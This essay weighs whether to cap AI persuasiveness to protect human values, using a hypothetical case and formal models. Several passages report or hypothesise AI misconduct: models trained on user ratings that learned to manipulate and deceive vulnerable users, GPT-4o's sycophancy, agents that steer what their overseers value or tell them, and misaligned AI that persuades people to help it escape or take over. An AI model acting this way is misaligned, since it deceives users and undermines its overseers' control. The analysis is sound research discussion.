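# Should AI systems be kept from becoming persuasive enough to change human values?

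## What the proposal would limit

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) generally want their systems to serve people's values. But a system that talks with people also influences them, and a capable enough one might change the values it should serve. One safeguard under discussion is to keep AI below the level of intelligence or persuasive skill at which it could do that, and to accept that the systems will be less useful as a result. People who discuss such a limit may have quite different rules in mind, partly because in everyday speech they don't clearly distinguish beliefs, preferences and values, and they use "persuasion" for anything from fair argument to deception.

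### A job abroad and an ageing father

In a hypothetical case, Ines, an engineer in Lisbon, gets a job offer in Toronto. Her father is 81 and lives alone two streets away from her. Most evenings for a month, she asks an AI assistant whether she should go. She leans towards staying at first, but by the end she takes the job, and being there for her father matters less to her than it did.

A belief is something Ines takes to be true, such as that her father would cope badly without her. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as staying over going. A value, such as her father's welfare or challenging work, is something she cares about for its own sake or uses to judge other things. Her preferences depend on both her values and her beliefs.

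Let *f* be the weight Ines gives to her father being well looked after, *w* the weight she gives to the new work, and *p* the probability she gives to his being well looked after if she leaves. She is sure he will be well looked after if she stays, so staying scores *f*. Going scores *w* + *pf*. She prefers to go when *w* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose she starts with *f* = 10, *w* = 4 and *p* = 0.5. The work counts for 4 and the risk to her father counts for 5, so she stays. The assistant then tells her about a good home-care service, and *p* rises to 0.7. The risk now counts for only 3, so she goes to Toronto. Her preference has changed because a belief changed, but her values haven't. If *p* instead stays at 0.5 and *f* drops from 10 to 7, the risk counts for 3.5, and she goes because a value has changed.

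Someone watching Ines pack couldn't tell whether she had only learned something or her values had changed. But suppose the home-care service later closes and *p* falls back to 0.5. If she had only learned something, Toronto again scores 4 against 5 for home, and she flies home. If her values had changed, Toronto still leads by 4 to 3.5, so she stays.

(Real cases are messier. People rarely know their own weights, and a month of conversation would probably move *f* and *p* together. Some economists and philosophers also doubt that values at the deepest level change at all. On their view people only learn new things about how to get what they already wanted.)

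### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each treats a person's capacity to reason. In its account, rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and works only if these hold up when the person thinks them over. Manipulation bypasses that reasoning, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats coercion as separate from both because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options.

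If an assistant laid out the Canadian visa rules and the price of home care in Lisbon, any influence this had on Ines would be rational persuasion. It might instead exaggerate the job's prospects, make her feel guilty for hesitating, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relied on its advice. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes all three tactics in its ten opening examples. It sorts most definitions of manipulation into roughly three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each group has problems. For instance, defining manipulation as hidden influence fits deception well but misses nagging and guilt trips, which the target almost always notices.

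Persuasion in the broad sense need not be deliberate. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion because it is hard to know whether an AI system has any. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. While talking with LaMDA, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient, although nobody at Google had wanted it to convince him of that.

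Whether influence is fair doesn't depend on what it changes. Lying to Ines about the waiting list for a care home would manipulate her but change only a belief. A frank, accurate conversation about what she might regret at sixty could change her values without manipulating her. A ban on manipulation would forbid only the lie. A limit meant to protect values would target the conversation, and would catch the lie only incidentally.

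### Capability and propensity

Persuasive capability is how far a system could influence people if it tried, or if someone told it to. Propensity is how often it tries in ordinary use. A system can be high in one and low in the other. Ines's assistant might be able to talk her into almost anything, yet spend the month listing considerations on both sides. A less persuasive assistant might argue for Toronto every evening without changing her mind.

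Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind support this. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India rated their view of a question in public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read information cards. Everyone rated their view again and then decided whether to act on it, in one task with money. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, without mentioning tactics. They counted the model's manipulative moves and separately measured how far people's beliefs and actions shifted.

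How often the model used manipulative moves did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A system that rarely manipulates may therefore still be able to influence people a great deal, so counting manipulative moves is a poor way to measure persuasive ability. However, the study doesn't cover Ines's situation, because the model had a hidden goal in every conversation and the results don't show what it does when a person simply asks for advice. They also don't show how persuasive it could become if a developer trained it to persuade.

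### Three versions of the proposal

The broadest version of the proposal is to build less intelligent systems. It assumes that changing people's values takes considerable intelligence, so a system with low enough general intelligence would not pose this risk. Ines's assistant would be worse at persuading her, but also worse at explaining her tax position or her father's prescriptions.

A narrower version of the proposal would remove an AI system's persuasive skill without limiting its general intelligence. Ines's assistant could then compare Portuguese and Canadian pension rules as well as any specialist, but it couldn't make a case that changed what she cares about, even if someone told it to.

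The most permissive version would allow persuasive systems but restrict what they may do. A developer might train the assistant never to manipulate, or to argue for one side only when a user asks. A legislature might ban certain uses. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

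Building less intelligent systems and removing persuasive skill are both capability limits, because each would leave a system unable to persuade beyond some level. Restricting use is a rule about behaviour and leaves the ability in place. The difference matters when somebody breaks the rule. If a thief copies the model, or its operator rewrites its instructions, an assistant that had only refrained from trying to change Ines's values can start trying, whereas one without the skill can't persuade her until someone trains the skill into it.

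### Where the worry came from

Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites whose contributors write about long-term risks from AI. In 2020 people there were discussing "persuasion tools". They imagined software that would find the most convincing argument for any conclusion and audience, and programs that would coach a user mid-conversation on how to win the other person over. Some feared that merely joining an argument would put a person's values at risk. Others expected societies to gradually become somewhat worse at reasoning together, and therefore worse at noticing dangers, including those from AI.

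The 2021 forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion would be easy to train because feedback is quick and cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and participants could report their opinions after each one. The essay expresses more doubt that a brief conversation could transform a wary stranger, since evolution should have made people hard to manipulate and political canvassing seems to have small effects. It presents long acquaintance as a more promising route to influence. Friends and partners probably shape people's views much more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or assistant would not be short of time to spend with people, as human persuaders are.

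A capability limit needs a level, and the essay makes some early attempts to define one. At the high level, a person who knows that the AI may be lying, and who talks to it for as long as they like, has an even chance of coming away trusting it above their other sources for at least the next few days. At a more moderate level, an assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that a person has an even chance of coming to rely on its advice where they cannot check the answer, and of letting it filter their news. Ines is roughly at this level. The author gave a 15% chance that the high level would be technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans, and a 30% chance for the moderate level, but called the figures "very made-up". Both definitions measure trust, so neither would detect a fall in *f*.

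The essay's remedies already included a capability limit, which was to build nothing too competent at persuasion. They also included banning manipulative systems and manipulative uses, and stopping people from spending too much time with AI. The author nonetheless judged the whole problem perhaps ten times smaller than the standard worry about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

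Burtell and Woodside warned in *Artificial Influence* that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to humanity's losing control of its own future. An AI system can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, it does not tire, and it costs little to keep talking. If such systems were more persuasive than, say, 99% of people, human beliefs might come to follow those of the systems or of the small group that runs them. Burtell and Woodside considered prohibition but expected it to have serious drawbacks, since almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of Thailand. A ban without large loopholes would have to cover a large part of AI, which suggests that an attempt to limit only persuasion could become a limit on AI in general. They also raised the possibility of reserving powerful systems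 for a few trusted governments or companies, which would still have the ability to persuade.

The idea reached a far larger public in late October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ..." (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Superhuman persuasion means persuasion clearly better than that of the best human persuaders. If it arrives first, a cap on general intelligence at about the human level would come too late, and only a lower cap or a limit on persuasion itself would work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has since surpassed expert humans, including champion debaters, in text conversation. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*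 (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of a comparable effect in elections or on social media.

Altman later described a different concern in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. He said he thought a good deal about a model that the whole world talks to, which learns from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something" without intending to. He treated this as separate from criminals misusing AI and from an AI deliberately seizing power. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade. A rule that forbids a system to *try* to change minds would not obviously cover the case Altman described.

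### Positions and points in dispute

People who accept that AI might change human values still disagree about the remedy. Some would keep AI from becoming persuasive enough to do so, and accept that this would make it less useful. Others would ban manipulation without limiting persuasive ability. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, has a similar aim. It calls for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor block legitimate ones, which are roughly those that people could endorse by their own judgement. Still others oppose any limit on persuasive ability. The disagreement depends on whether an AI that deals with people can leave their values unchanged, whether conversations with it change values or only opinions, whether developers can separate persuasive skill from general capability, and whether anyone could enforce a limit.

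## The case for keeping AI below the point where it can change values

Three arguments support limiting how persuasive AI systems become. If developers score a system on how well it satisfies people, it can raise its score by changing what satisfies them. If they train it on human approval of its moral arguments, they reward whatever convinces people, because nobody can check a moral argument the way a computer checks a proof. And a system with goals its developers did not intend could talk people into serving those goals, or leave them with preferences they would have rejected after more careful thought. These arguments assume different things about how persuasive the system is and whether its goals are good, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

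### Raising the score by changing the person

Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. One proposed workaround is value learning, which means designing an AI to find out what people value and act on it.

Let *a* be an action open to such a system, outcome(*a*) what happens as a result, and values(*a*) the values people hold afterwards. U gives a score to an outcome as judged by a set of values. The system chooses *a* to maximise

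U(outcome(*a*), values(*a*)).

The action appears twice in the formula, so the system can raise the score either by bringing about a better outcome or by changing the values used to judge it. Nothing in the formula favours better outcomes.

Suppose Ines's AI assistant earns a score from 0 to 10 for how satisfied she is a year later. It could take her values as they are and find her a decent job in Lisbon, duller than a job she could take in Toronto but close to her father. She would give that year a 6. Or it could spend a month making her father matter less to her, and then help her move to Toronto. She would give that year a 9, although by the values she started with it would be a 3.

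| Plan | Score by her present values | Score by the values she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Serve her present values | 6 | 6 |
| Change her values, then serve the new ones | 3 | 9 |

A system that maximises the formula compares 6 with 9 and changes Ines's values. If it judged both plans by her present values, it would compare 6 with 3 and leave her values alone. Asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would sincerely answer 9.

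If the system can't affect values at all, both ways of scoring give the same answer. A capability limit relies on this. It leaves the faulty formula in place and takes away the actions that would exploit it. In this example, it wouldn't even have to take away all of them. Suppose the assistant can move Ines only a fraction *t* of the way to the new values, and her score for Toronto rises in proportion, to 3 + 6*t*. Changing her pays only if *t* is more than a half. An assistant that could move her a third of the way would get 5 for Toronto, and would do better to find her the job in Lisbon. (Having only two plans makes this look tidier than it is. With hundreds of plans available, there would probably be one that was almost as good as the Lisbon job by her present values and needed only a small nudge to beat it.)

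A system built to serve human values may not protect them. According to a familiar argument, an agent with a definite goal won't change that goal, because its later self would then do less to achieve the original goal. But the system in the example can change people's values without changing its own goal, which is to satisfy whatever values people have. Similarly, a caterer whose contract tells him to serve what the guests enjoy could spend the first hour getting them used to cheap wine. This would save him money for the rest of the evening without breaking the contract.

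Value learning is under-determined, meaning that the instruction to serve human values doesn't settle what an AI system should do. People's values come partly from their genes and partly from upbringing, education, religion and other influences. The same people could therefore have come to hold any of a wide range of values, and a world that suited any of those would satisfy the instruction. Parents and preachers already shift people's values within this range. A more persuasive system could shift them further, and the instruction doesn't specify where it should stop. If anything, the instruction favours values that are simple and take few resources to satisfy. The system might also make people so agreeable that they approve of whatever it does.

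A rule against harming people would help somewhat, because many of the harsher ways of changing someone's values, such as terror or crippling guilt, do visible damage. But a good school or a long friendship also changes values, and nobody can point to a neutral upbringing that would show what a person's "true" values are. Scoring by unaltered values requires a baseline, and all the candidates have difficulties.

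Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analysed a closely related problem, in which a system steers what it will learn about right and wrong. His hypothetical agent considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can also ask its programmer first, and it can predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay unsure and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, because asking would score 3 and staying unsure only 1.5.

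The agent in this example only decides whether to ask, but Armstrong lists ways a more capable agent could influence the answer. It could choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, or word the question in a leading way. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people. Most of these tactics require a good understanding of people but not much eloquence.

Armstrong's remedy is to change the agent's design. He requires that, for every candidate value *u* and action *a*, the agent's expected future probability that *u* is correct equals its present probability:

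E[P(*u* is correct | *a*)] = P(*u* is correct).

The agent can still expect to learn, but it can't expect its own action to push its view in a particular direction. Armstrong shows that this condition alone is not enough. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be moral, and it will be able to make three of one and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which. Hearing that "the moral one is the hard one", meaning the one it can make only once, would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1. It would therefore avoid hearing this, even though the probability that each is moral would remain one half on average. To prevent this, Armstrong requires the condition to hold given any fact as well. He also describes an "indifferent" agent, which gains nothing from blocking or encouraging a change in its values.

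If developers could build these properties into a capable system, they would have much less need to limit it. But Armstrong noted that nobody yet knew how to make general agents that satisfied his condition on probabilities. The condition also causes a problem when people's values can change. If "correct" means whatever people value in the end, an agent that can persuade them to change their values can change which answer is correct. The condition forbids this, but it also forbids any advice that would predictably affect people's values. To avoid that, someone has to define "correct" without referring to the values people hold after the agent has influenced them, which again requires a baseline.

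### What happens when models train on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to manipulate the people who rate them to get better ratings. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded the models for winning approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treated the others properly, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

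The models were small even for their time, and the users were simulated. The experiments measured how models win approval in a conversation, not whether anyone's values changed. But they do support one step of the incentive argument, that training on approval can produce manipulation nobody asked for, even when only a few users are susceptible.

A milder case involving real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. *abramdemski s shortform*, on LessWrong, describes a possible future in which companies keep training on such ratings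 too simplistically and correct the results only when the public objects, while the models become more persuasive. The GPT-4o episode shows that at least the first part of this forecast is realistic.

The incentive argument applies even to a system that isn't a superhuman persuader and hasn't gone wrong in the usual sense, since Ines's assistant does exactly what its score rewards. But the score must cover a long enough period for changing someone to raise it. If the assistant were rated at the end of every evening, it might flatter Ines all month without ever being rewarded for changing what she cares about.

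### Moral arguments that nobody can check

Even without that incentive, an AI might change people's values by giving them moral arguments that are convincing but wrong. A computer can catch a false step in a mathematical proof by checking each line, but moral philosophy has no such test. The usual evidence that a moral argument is good is that thoughtful people find it convincing.

Suppose a developer wants an AI that is good at moral philosophy. The developer has it write arguments and pays professional philosophers to approve or reject them. Let *q* be the share of its arguments that are correct, *s* the share of correct arguments that the philosophers approve, and *e* the share of wrong arguments that they approve. The AI's approval rate is then

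*qs* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

With a perfect proof checker, *s* is 1 and *e* is 0, so the rate is *q*, and the AI can improve only by being right more often. With philosophers, the numbers might be *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.4, which gives a rate of 0.6. The developer would see the same improvement, to 0.8, whether the AI had stopped being wrong or was still wrong half the time and had learned to make its wrong arguments as convincing as its right ones.

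At first, a correct argument was twice as likely to convince the philosophers as a wrong one, so finding an argument convincing was some evidence that it was correct. Once *e* has risen to 0.8, finding an argument convincing is no longer evidence that it is correct.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that if AI became far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful, widespread AI-generated arguments would undermine people's grounds for any belief they had formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, in which a person learns that the support for a belief is unreliable, but not that the belief is false. If Ines found out that her assistant could have argued just as convincingly for staying, she would have to stop treating her conviction as a reason to go, though she would have no new reason to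 think that going was a mistake. The paper also predicts that such systems would intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that support what they already want to believe.

Some moral philosophy consists of proofs. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both follow certain axioms of rational choice under risk, and society agrees with any preference that everyone shares, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual welfare. A computer can check that the conclusion follows, but not whether the axioms are right for a society, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject one of them. Even if an AI found many more such theorems, people would still have to choose between the axioms, and a persuasive but mistaken argument could sway their choice.

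This worry applies to a system that is trying to help. The AI may be convinced by its own mistaken argument, in which case it uses no lies or tricks and a rule against manipulation wouldn't catch it. *Risks from AI persuasion* concentrated on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before scheming AI. Its author later thought that it had focused too much on this question, and that the bigger risk may come after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense but are still not "philosophically competent" enough to handle persuasive systems. A civilisation that adopted a mistaken ethics and built its laws and its next generation of AI around it might never correct the mistake.

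One reply is that people can recognize good philosophy that they couldn't have produced themselves. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, bases a proposal on this. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the AIs agreed with them. The best of these AIs would then grade a slightly better generation, and so on. If separately trained systems reached the same conclusions, that would be some evidence that the conclusions were true. The essay also presents a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to whichever did best.

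Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if they didn't, they would probably come closer than humans do. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that such plans might fail, because careful reasoning might only make wrong starting points more consistent, and an ideal Kantian might reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian.

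Shulman's plan seems stronger than the ladder, because it selects AIs on questions where being convincing doesn't help. The ladder depends on graders who can tell good arguments from convincing ones, and training on their approval may weaken that ability at every step. Agreement between systems is also weaker evidence if they all learned from the same human writing. Still, the uncheckability argument would be much weaker if either plan worked, or if someone found a way to train AI to be right without making it more convincing.

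### Human help and lasting preferences

Both arguments so far apply to systems that do what their makers intended. The risk of misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a further reason for a limit. Tadepalli notes that such a system could convince people to act on its behalf before it could act on its own. It might need someone to copy it to another computer, sign a contract or ignore an alarm.

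In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers superhuman persuasion central to many of the earliest and most likely ways AI could take over. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include choosing which true facts to present and changing what people expect others to do. For instance, if each general in an army comes to believe that all the others support a coup, they may all join it, making the belief true. Linch's examples of superhuman persuasion are an AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, rather than hypnosis or irresistible arguments. Linch thinks that outside the laboratory, today's systems are still less persuasive than professionals.

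People might protect themselves from a very persuasive AI by refusing to talk to it. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a suggestion from senior people in the AI field that such an AI could talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. It asks who would volunteer to talk to it next after one world leader had come out with completely rearranged views. One reason it gives for staying away is not wanting one's own values changed. It also argues that an AI able to persuade people despite this reluctance would need a detailed understanding of human reactions, and that the same general intelligence would let it notice that escaping its operators' control would serve its goals.

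But people would be on their guard only if the AI was known for changing minds, and it might instead be known for being right. *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, an exchange on LessWrong, includes the suggestion that a system may not need to be all that persuasive, because decision-makers will come to trust it after seeing it succeed in many areas. Suppose a minister has used an AI for two years to plan hospital budgets and forecast energy demand, and it has nearly always been right. It then advises her that a proposed inspection of large computing centres would waste money. She can't check this herself, and it is reasonable for her to trust its record. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that the system may not have to lie, since it can often persuade by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. The essay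 also leaves open how much it would help to have a second AI argue the other side.

A misaligned system might try to spread its values instead of taking over. If it had unusual values and more than ordinary intelligence, it could promote them as people do, by writing and making videos, or by quietly taking them for granted in its conversations. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of gaining complete control of the future if it hides its aims and waits, and a 50% chance of bringing 2% of the future into line with its values by open influence. Influence then gives it 1% of the future on average, against 0.5% from waiting, with less risk of ending up with nothing. It also doesn't have to be very persuasive in any single conversation. An assistant with a billion users would change a million people's values if it changed those of one user in a thousand.

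An AI that openly promotes its values is in some ways less worrying than one that hides them, because people have a better chance of noticing it. Its influence may also reach only fairly superficial values, some of which hardly matter. If an AI had an odd preference for striped flags, people could give it striped flags and lose nothing, but they would lose a lot if it wanted them to spend all their time making them. Either way, attempts to change human values could begin well before any AI was able to take over, so a limit designed only to prevent a takeover might come too late to prevent them.

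Linch also worries that persuasion could entrench preferences that better reflection would not have produced. This could happen even if no AI system is misaligned. Events such as the closure of Ines's home-care service can correct a false belief, but not a changed value. People also teach their values to their children and write them into laws. If they train later AI systems to serve those values too, the systems will reinforce them. The extreme case is value lock-in, where one set of values is so firmly fixed that later reflection can't revise it.

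Linch calls for much more action against superhuman persuasion, but that action need not include a cap on capability. A note in the essay also weakens its support for limiting persuasion specifically. Linch wrote most of the essay before news in November 2026 about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before AI research is fully automated, and leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the higher priority.

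### How low the limit would have to be

Arguments that assume less about AI's abilities support lower limits on its persuasiveness. To take over by eloquence alone, an AI would probably have to be close to or above the level of the best human persuaders, so a cap at the level of a competent professional would prevent it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* puts the dangerous level only a little above the human range, because people have weaknesses that even existing AI can exploit, and because anyone who controlled the leading models would have enormous leverage. One participant in the discussion doubts that AI will reach that level soon, because persuading others has long helped people to have children, which suggests that evolution has already made humans rather good at it.

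Making an AI less eloquent would do little to reduce its influence if people believe it because it is usually right. A limit on that influence would have to make the AI less reliable, or at least stop officials from depending on it for decisions they can't check. With moral arguments that readers can't check, the danger begins when wrong arguments convince careful readers about as often as right ones do. When that happens depends as much on the readers as on the AI, and it would happen sooner with the general public than with professional philosophers.

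The incentive argument leads to the lowest limit. Ordinary parents, teachers and friends change people's values, so an AI system only as persuasive as they are could do so too, given enough time with someone. Keeping AI below the point where it can change anyone's values would therefore mean keeping it well below ordinary human persuasiveness, which would rule out many systems already in use. Supporters of the limit can instead settle for a higher cap and accept some influence. They would then be claiming that the cap keeps the influence small and slow enough for people to notice and resist, which is more plausible than claiming that it prevents any change in values.

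### The good advice that a limit would forgo

Any of these caps would also deprive people of good advice. An adviser that can't change anyone's mind is little use to someone who is wrong. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had good evidence that doctors could prevent deaths in maternity wards by washing their hands, but he failed to convince most of his colleagues. An AI that made a similar discovery under a strict limit on persuasion might also fail to convince people.

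*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that AI advisers that reason well might recognise the danger of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, and advise against it. That would help only if people followed the advice. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that AI will probably come closer than humans to the correct moral answers, then keeping AI out of moral questions also has a drawback, because people would go on making their own mistakes.

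Honest advice can be very persuasive. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. Binder compares this to the work of a market maker, who profits by standing ready to buy and sell shares, a service that traders want. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the person and whoever runs the AI. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent system would probably be a superhuman persuader even if it never manipulated anyone, and a cap on persuasion would have to stop it from giving people good reasons.

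The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if good arguments are enough to persuade world leaders to ban dangerous AI, people can present them now. If it takes much more than that, an AI that could persuade them has a dangerous ability. This reasoning works well for a ban because people already have the arguments. It works less well for advice that nobody has thought of yet. Semmelweis's colleagues, for example, couldn't have looked up the case for washing their hands before someone had made it.

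Supporters of a limit can also reply that people can raise a cap later but may never undo a lasting change in values. Suppose humanity could build unlimited systems in 10 years with a 10% chance of a permanent disaster, or in 110 years with a 5% chance. If it avoids disaster and spreads across the galaxy, which is roughly a flat disc, the number of inhabited worlds grows with the square of time, and the total number of lives lived on them grows with the cube. Over a million years, starting a century late reduces that total by about 3 × 100/1,000,000, or 0.03%. Raising the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 95% increases the expected total by about 5.6%.

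By that calculation, the good advice people would miss during the wait hardly matters. But the result depends on counting lives a million years from now as heavily as present ones, and on assuming that the wait would halve the risk and that every government and company would keep to the limit for a century. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today, many of whom might live longer or better with a more capable adviser, could accept the arithmetic and still reject the limit.

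## The case for banning manipulation and leaving ability alone

Supporters of a ban on manipulation would let developers make AI systems as persuasive as they can, but forbid the systems to manipulate people. They think this would avoid the loss of good advice that a limit on persuasive ability would bring. In their view, whether a system does wrong depends on how it changes someone's mind, not on how good it is at changing minds.

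Everyday cases of persuasion give some support to banning manipulation without limiting persuasive ability. Someone who follows a valid proof can hardly avoid believing the conclusion, but the mathematician who showed it to them hasn't wronged them. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'*, a philosophy paper, argues that the idea that influence is acceptable only if people can easily resist it fits poorly with clear cases of rational persuasion. People also seek out persuasion, as when they pay a coach to keep them studying or exercising.

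### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Ammann (2023) applies this way of thinking to values in *1. Premise one* and the essays that follow it. She argues that AI developers face a "Value Change Problem" and should avoid building systems that change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. Her argument has three premises: people's values are malleable, some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can influence how they change.

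On the first premise, Ammann describes three kinds of value change. A meat-eater who comes to think that animals matter morally, and becomes a vegetarian, has replaced a value. Someone who values courage may come to value compassion as well. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may refine that value to rule out other kinds of deception. A change counts as genuine only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts, and only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a powerful state because it keeps the peace. If only one of these outcomes had been possible, the child would merely have developed a value it already had.

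Her main argument for malleability is that people have limited minds and keep meeting things they have never considered, so they have to form new stances. If those stances had been there all along, people's minds would already have to represent everything they would ever care about. Ines, at ten, could hardly have had a hidden view on how far to trust an AI assistant.

Sceptics reply that only shallow values change. Someone who likes chocolate may value a yellow box because they think it contains chocolates, and lose interest when they find it empty. A person who comes to love poetry may likewise have found only a new source of the pleasure they always wanted. Ammann accepts that some values, such as not being hungry, are harder to change than others, but her premise fails only if the deeper values never change.

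The case for banning manipulation doesn't depend on settling this. In one of Ammann's examples, a woman named Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. These methods are objectionable whether Elsa has gained a new value or only a new way to satisfy an old wish to belong.

Ammann compares Elsa with Daniel, who finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening to records and going to concerts until he loves jazz. Both end up with the same value, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa, so the difference must lie in how they got there. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it also concerns procedure, so a fairly elected government can be legitimate even if it governs badly.

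A test of procedure, which judges how a person's values changed, has an important advantage over a test of results because nobody has to choose a standard for judging the outcome. That choice is difficult because the change has altered the person's own standards. Ines's old and new values gave very different scores to a year in Toronto, and neither score is obviously the right one to use.

Ammann's criterion is how far the person determines the change, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point. He also began with an incomplete grasp of its value, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods undermined her control over what followed.

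Many cases lie between these two. Finley has no view of jazz, but a video site keeps recommending clips about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, the site chose the clips largely for commercial reasons, and such sites can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

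Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point, and it has problems. Parents shape their children's values long before the children can direct the process. Becoming a parent also changes many people's values, and nobody can stop halfway, but few would call that illegitimate. The criterion would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. Ammann accepts this consequence because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. Another problem is that outside interests may already have shaped people's inclinations. Leaders have stirred up jingoism for their own ends, and employers gain when people value professional success for its own sake. If Ines's interest in the Toronto job partly began that way, it is hard to say how self-determined even a careful month of exploring it would be.

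The third premise, that AI can influence how values change, needs less argument. AI systems already affect what information people see and how they think about it. Less obviously, they can also prevent changes. Suppose George asks an assistant to help him find a new hobby, and it matches its suggestions to what he already values. The suggestions may all be sensible, but George may never meet anything he would have had to learn to value. Ammann also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and stop noticing what the measure leaves out. For example, students who concentrate on their grades may lose sight of curiosity. An AI that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria could make this worse, because it would reliably discard unusual candidates who might have changed the firm's idea of what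 it wanted.

Ammann considers it harmful to prevent legitimate changes in values. Most people would call a society authoritarian if it arbitrarily stopped its members from exploring new ways to live. She also adapts an argument from John Stuart Mill: people have often been wrong about what matters, so they need room to change their minds. This is a problem with protecting Ines by having the assistant score every plan by her present values. The assistant would have no reason to manipulate her, but also none to show her anything she might come to care about later.

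### What a designer could forbid

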